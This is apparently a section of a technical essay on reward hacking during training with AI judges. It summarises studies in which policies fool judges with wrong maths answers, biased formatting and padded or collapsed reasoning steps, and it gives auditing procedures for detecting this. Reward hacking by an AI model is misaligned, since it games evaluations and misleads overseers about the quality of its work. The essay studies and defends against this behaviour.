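Exploitation is easier to measure in mathematics because an experimenter can check each answer without a reference judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and each policy was rewarded when the judge marked its solution correct.

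Wang first measured each judge on the policy's own starting answers, using the AUC, which is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang also set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones passed it. These are the results for six of the judges with the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters:

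| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 33%, 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
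| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |

Better judges were harder to exploit. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation between AUC and how deeply the policy fooled the judge was −0.69. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but the relationship is clearer than in the Meta–Yale results. Wang's judges varied widely in ability and were tested on the policy's own answers, whereas most judges in the other study had similar agreement scores on answers from other models. An accuracy test can therefore be used to rule out a weak judge, but not to choose reliably between two good ones.

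Even the best judge in the table ended up accepting nearly three times as many wrong solutions as it did at the start, although the policy that wrote them was one-fifteenth its size. So its starting error rate was a poor estimate of its error rate in training.

None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any check, a gain small enough to be noise. Wang also trained both policies with rewards based on the correct answers. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges probably held it back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them. The drop to 9% under the weakest judge is evidence against that judge, because accuracy stayed at about 33% when the reward came from correct answers.

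The policies did this without invented rules or other obvious tricks. In one example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a solution in which every step was right until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Such errors are harder to spot by reading than the refusals in the Meta–Yale study.

Accuracy during training can also overstate progress. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled solutions rose by 23 points in 50 steps. Its accuracy when it always chose the most probable token rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy's most likely answers even more likely.

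### Criteria that bend towards the answer

A judge's own procedure can also introduce an order effect. Many judges write criteria before scoring an answer. A judge that has already read the answer may choose criteria that favor it. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this problem principle drift and identifies it as a cause of exploitation.

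An invented example shows how a policy could profit. A judge rates two answers on three qualities and takes a weighted average:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Fixed weights (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weights bent towards style (20%, 20%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Showy | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The balanced answer beats the showy one when the judge's weights are fixed, but not if the showy answer leads the judge to give style more weight, even though its ratings of each quality are unchanged. The policy can therefore focus on whichever quality is easiest to improve, rather than all of them, and rely on the judge to give that quality more weight.

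The paper's remedy is to have the judge write its criteria from the question alone, before it reads and scores the answers. The paper reports that this makes training more stable and the judge much harder to fool, and that the resulting policies give better answers on creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks.

To prevent drift, the judge has to write its criteria in a separate call, without the answer in the prompt. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so asking for the criteria first isn't enough if the same prompt contains the answer. The judge can reuse the criteria for every answer to the same question, so a group of eight answers needs only one extra call.

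This distinction also matters for RightDiff, which has a judge list the differences between two answers before turning them into criteria. Listing the differences first helps the judge notice relevant details but leaves it open to drift. Criteria that change from pair to pair can also produce preference cycles.

In the Meta–Yale study, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write fixed criteria for each prompt without seeing any answers. They gave these criteria to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge during both its own training and the policy's. The judge's agreement with the reference judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, and agreement for a judge without fine-tuning rose from 41.7 to 60.9. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge still exploited it. Fixed criteria prevent an answer from changing the standard, but a judge can still be wrong about whether the answer meets it.

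The quality of the criteria matters too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that judges barely improved when they used principles they had written themselves, but improved considerably when the researchers kept only the principles that led to correct scores. The second result shows what good principles could achieve, but a pipeline can't select them this way without knowing the right answers.

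### A formatting bias from less than 1% of the data

A policy can exploit a reward model in the same way when the error comes from the preference labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

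They then tested how little biased data is needed to give a reward model such a preference. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the share of 200 test pairs in which the reward model scored the formatted version higher.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
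|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs before the formatted examples were removed, so the added 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Random errors in 0.7% of labels would hardly matter, since they would shrink each preference's margin by only 1.4%. The added pairs had a much larger effect because they all pointed the same way.

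The experiment also made the bias unusually easy to learn. After filtering, only the added pairs had this formatting, so the data contained no counterexamples. The same number of biased pairs would probably have less influence in a dataset where formatted answers sometimes lose.

The percentages also measure only how often the formatted answer scored higher, not by how much. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for formatting decides which one scores higher. Whether the bias matters therefore depends on what a policy learns to do with it.

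Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to rank five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. The trained policies used more bold text and more lists. This happened even with the reward model trained without biased pairs, which had shown almost no preference for lists in the test. Either the test missed a small bias, or the better answers in each group of five tended to contain lists.

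The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers in each round and learns from their rankings. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and later rounds increased it further. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, also amplified the formatting more than ordinary DPO did. A policy that keeps receiving scores on new answers can move further towards the bias than a fixed dataset would allow.

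In a later test, deleting the formatted examples removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one that captures the effect of formatting. Treating bold text and lists separately, they reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 54.0%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But developers have to know which feature to remove, and they may not find out until the policy has exploited it.

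### Three exploits in step-by-step rewards

Detailed rewards give a policy more to exploit. A process reward model judges each step of a solution, not just the result. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built several such models with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. The policy learned three ways to earn reward without solving problems better.

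In the most damaging case, the policy attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could already solve. The reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks. With two of the three reward models, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The policy did not exploit the third model, which gave only a final verdict, until about step 400.

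A rule stopped this collapse by giving an answer no reward unless it contained exactly one final result with no text after it. With the rule in place, the policy trained with the best reward model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers. That lead is uncertain because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

In the Meta–Yale study, by contrast, instructions in the judge's prompt failed repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues checked the format outside the judge, so the trained policy couldn't get around the rule by persuading the judge. Such a check works only for defects that a program can recognise, and a made-up policy or a fluent but wrong calculation is much harder to detect.

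The next exploit appeared when part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict.

The policy began to split simple calculations into more steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270. If each version has one wrong step, the longer one's reward is only 0.01 higher. But when every solution in a group gets the same final verdict, only the share of correct steps separates their rewards, and GRPO magnifies even a tiny difference.

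A different formula led the policy to do the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution. The algorithm normalised these rewards across the group, then gave each step the sum of its own normalised reward and those of all later steps. Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with nine. The single step earns 1 and each of the nine earns 0.11, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.27. After normalisation, the single step gets +3 and each of the nine gets −0.33. The first step of the longer solution therefore receives a total of −3, although it is correct. This part of the advantage had a weight of only 0.2, but it always pushed towards fewer steps.

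In this third case, the formula that converts the reward model's verdicts into a reward creates the incentive, even if the model makes no mistakes. Some slot assignments and tie rules can do the same in pairwise judging. An auditor who checks only the judge's accuracy would miss this incentive.

Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for agreement among its own answers, treating the most common of 16 as correct. For about 150 steps this worked as well as using known answers. Then accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Consistent answers were easier to produce than correct ones, as they were for judges trained to be consistent.

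### Why these errors were exploitable

In each of these cases, the policy controlled the content that triggered the error, and the same content triggered it again and again. The basic policy-gradient formula shows why both conditions matter. The expected update is the average of

(quality + judge's error) × (direction that makes this answer more likely).

Errors in AI feedback that are unrelated to the text favor some answers and penalize others by chance, so their average effect on the policy is zero. This applies to random mistakes, and to position bias when the bias is constant and a coin toss assigns the slots. An error triggered by a particular kind of text pushes the policy in the same direction every time, and the effects add up.

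A policy can exploit a judge's error even if the error occurs on only some prompts. Suppose a stock phrase raises the judge's score by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Using the phrase everywhere raises the average score by 0.2. If the policy can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can use the phrase only where it helps and raise the average by 0.6.

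## Checking a training run for exploitation

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how far a policy will exploit it, so an auditor also has to check the policy while it trains. The procedure below compares checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy, with a fixed set of answers:

1. Before training, set aside about 1,000 prompts that the policy will never train on. Store an anchor answer to each one from a model about as strong as the starting policy, and store the policy's own starting answers as well. Fix the judge's version, prompt and sampling settings.
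2. At each checkpoint, generate a new answer to every prompt and have the training judge compare it with the anchor in both orders.
3. Count consistent wins, consistent losses and flips separately. Note which slot each flip favours, and repeat some calls in the same order to measure random error.
4. Repeat the comparisons with a reference judge from another model family. Neither judge should have learned from the other's verdicts.
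5. Have people read the answers that the training judge rated highest, along with a random sample of the rest.

Fixed anchors also reveal when a policy cycles through the same behaviors. They stop being useful once the policy wins almost every comparison. The auditor then needs stronger anchors, and should judge one checkpoint against both the old and new sets so that the two series of win rates can be joined.

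### Splitting a win rate into wins and flips

Suppose the training judge compares 1,000 pairs at the start of training and again later, and the pipeline counts a flip as half a win.

| Result | Start | Later | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent wins | 400 | 420 | +2 points |
| Flips | 200 | 400 | +10 points |
| Consistent losses | 400 | 180 | none |
| Win rate | 50% | 62% | +12 points |

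Ten of the twelve points come from flips. The 20 extra wins are within sampling error, so the only solid finding is that many consistent losses have turned into flips. Discarding flips would also hide this, because the win rate would then be 70% (420 of 600 decided pairs).

The policy may have learned to write in a way that confuses the judge. Alternatively, its answers may have improved from clearly worse than the anchors to about as good, and flips are naturally common between answers of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports the second explanation in general, since it finds that even a well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent on such pairs.

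But an even improvement across all prompts wouldn't produce these numbers. Suppose the quality gaps follow a bell curve and a pair flips whenever its gap is smaller than the judge's slot bias. If every answer improved by the same amount, enough to cut losses to 180, wins would rise to about 660 and flips would fall to about 160. To get 400 flips, the spread of the gaps has to shrink by more than half. That could happen if the policy repaired its worst answers and improved little elsewhere. An auditor can check this by looking at the prompts the policy used to lose.

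The direction of the flips hints at why they have increased, because it shows whether the slot bias b has changed. If 150 flips favour the first slot and 50 the second at the start, b is 0.55. A later split of 300 to 100 leaves b unchanged, so near parity is the more likely explanation. A later split of 380 to 20 raises b to 1.47, which suggests that the new answers make the judge more sensitive to order. A split that moves towards even suggests more random verdicts.

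A better test is to have the judge compare the policy's new answers with the policy's starting answers, in both orders, on the prompts that went from a consistent loss to a flip. If an answer used to trail the anchor by 3 points and has caught up, it now leads its old version by 3. With b = 1, it should win in both orders 87% of the time and flip 13% of the time. If the new answer is no better than the old one but its wording has raised b to 5, about 99% of these comparisons will flip. If doubt remains, people can compare the new answers with the anchors without knowing which is which. They should choose each about equally often if the new answers have nearly caught up, and mostly prefer the anchors if the wording has only raised b.

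Neither the split nor the change of opponent will detect a policy whose answers mislead the judge in both orders, because those answers count as consistent wins against both the anchors and the policy's own earlier answers.

### How many pairs to judge

The number of pairs depends on the smallest change worth detecting. To tell a flip rate of 10% from one of 15%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each checkpoint needs

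n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680 pairs.

Each pair takes two calls, so this is about 1,360 calls per judge. Detecting a jump from 20% to 40%, as in the example, would take about 80 pairs, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800. The formula treats the checkpoints as separate samples. Reusing the same prompts usually reduces the number of pairs needed somewhat, because a prompt that produced a flip once is more likely to produce one again.

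Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With 30 checkpoints and a 5% significance level, one or two will look different from the start of the run even if nothing has changed. It's therefore sensible to confirm an alarm on a second set of prompts before stopping training.

Some flips are noise rather than an effect of order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated each comparison ten times in the same order on 80 prompts from Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed 6% to 8% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's about 3% of the time. All of Gemini's changes came from roughly a fifth of the prompts. Noise of this size could account for much of a 10% flip rate. If a policy's answers move closer to the anchors, the noise will probably grow, so the auditor has to measure it again at later checkpoints.

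Adding judges doesn't proportionally reduce the number of pairs needed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, took repeated samples of 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. The difference between two sets of answers was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. A pair's quirks affect all ten votes on it, so the pair is the right unit to count.

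### What a reference judge detects

The clearest warning is a reference judge's score that falls while the training judge's score rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, checked for this every 20 steps while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to satisfy written criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. On medical questions, both scores rose until the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It then declined while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

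Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause such a divergence, because it would shift a whole curve up or down without changing its shape. That holds if the bias adds or subtracts the same amount from every score, but not if it depends on a feature of the answers that changes during training. If the reference judge penalizes long answers and the policy's answers grow longer, the reference score will fall even if readers welcome the extra detail. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge's errors may change with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. Both checks pointed to template-like shortcuts.

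Severe degradation is easier to catch than subtle exploitation. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma policy on a reward model's scores and had DeepSeek-V3 compare ten checkpoints with the starting model. The reward kept rising as the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the policy won only 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an unchanged policy would score 50%. Almost any competent reference judge would have detected a drop this large, so we can learn little from this result about subtler exploitation.

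A more detailed measure covers only the policy's recent gains. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, listed the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They then counted how many of these a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously judged unsatisfied.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
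|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the panel rejected most of the late gains on both kinds of question. A credit was counted as rejected only if all three panel members rejected it, so the figures are probably too low, unless all three wrongly rejected the same credits.

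The reference judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but the panel rated them lower on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. A reference judge that uses the training rubric can detect mistakes in applying it, but it will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. The auditor should therefore also ask for an overall preference without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders on individual criteria, so its overall preferences are less well supported.

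They also tested a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the auditor calculates how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The measure takes little compute and can indicate when to stop training. But it tracks success on the rubric, so it misses problems the rubric doesn't cover, as does a reference judge that uses a rubric.

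The most serious failure is a weakness that both judges share. In the Meta–Yale study, the invented rules fooled both the training judge and the reference judge, so the judges did not diverge. Public benchmarks can fail in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding 0.5 to the reward when an answer had a certain feature. One policy, which learned to praise its own answers, scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But it scored higher than that policy on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5.

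### Why extra judges add little

Using several reference judges would solve the problem of shared weaknesses if they made independent mistakes. To measure how far they fall short of that, researchers convert a panel of n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of additional judges could raise this above 2.6.

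When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, practically the same as its best member's 71.8%. The sentences being judged were deliberately ambiguous, but Kohli also found an effective number of about two independent judges on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers.

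Newer and more accurate judges aren't more independent of each other. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although they came from three companies, together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

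Mixing in smaller open-weight models adds judges whose errors are nearly independent of the frontier models' errors, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. The correlation between the two groups' errors was just 0.07, and a bank of six frontier and five open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.8. But random errors are uncorrelated too, and the open-weight judges were right on only 66% of pairs. The mixed bank's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, and 71.3% of the time on a set of safety comparisons, compared with 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues measured all this on existing answers. A policy that searches for answers its judge overrates may find the ones that other judges overrate too.

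A panel is more useful for monitoring if the auditor plots each judge separately, because a majority vote would hide a decline that only one judge detects.

### Reading the answers

People who read a policy's answers can notice a trick that nobody thought to test for, as Liu and colleagues did when they read their policy's refusals. The highest-scoring answers are the best place to look. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation partly by when 15% to 30% of the top-scoring answers contained the planted feature. At those rates, a person who reads ten top-scoring answers has an 80% to 97% chance of seeing at least one example. With twenty answers, the chance is at least 96%.

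People can read an example of an exploit without recognising it. Five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers without knowing the training step or the reward, and any two of them agreed on 85.1% of the labels on average. But the instructions told them which feature to look for, so the audit shows that people can agree on a known trick but doesn't measure how often they would discover an unknown one. Human readers are also likely to miss ordinary-looking errors, like those in the mathematics experiment.

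A language model can read far more answers than a person can. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed and tests the guess on the training logs, all without seeing the planted bias. With its better underlying model, the agent found exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late on one run. Two simpler monitors, which examined each sampled step in isolation, each missed three of the six. Comparing steps matters because a closing line of self-praise looks harmless until it appears in almost every answer. All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

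Human review is still needed when automated detectors agree. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labelled whether AI agents had used planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agreed on 93.6% of runs. In 23 cases where the models agreed and a person also gave a clear label, the person disagreed with them in 5. The researchers had picked mostly difficult cases for human review, so this 22% disagreement overstates the usual error rate, but it shows that models from two families can both be wrong about whether exploitation occurred.

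What reviewers can find also depends on which answers they read. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating in programming tasks, the researchers manually reviewed every problem that a language model or an automated test had flagged. This removes false alarms, but it can't reveal a trick that every detector missed. The random sample in step 5 gives reviewers a chance to find one. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including it.
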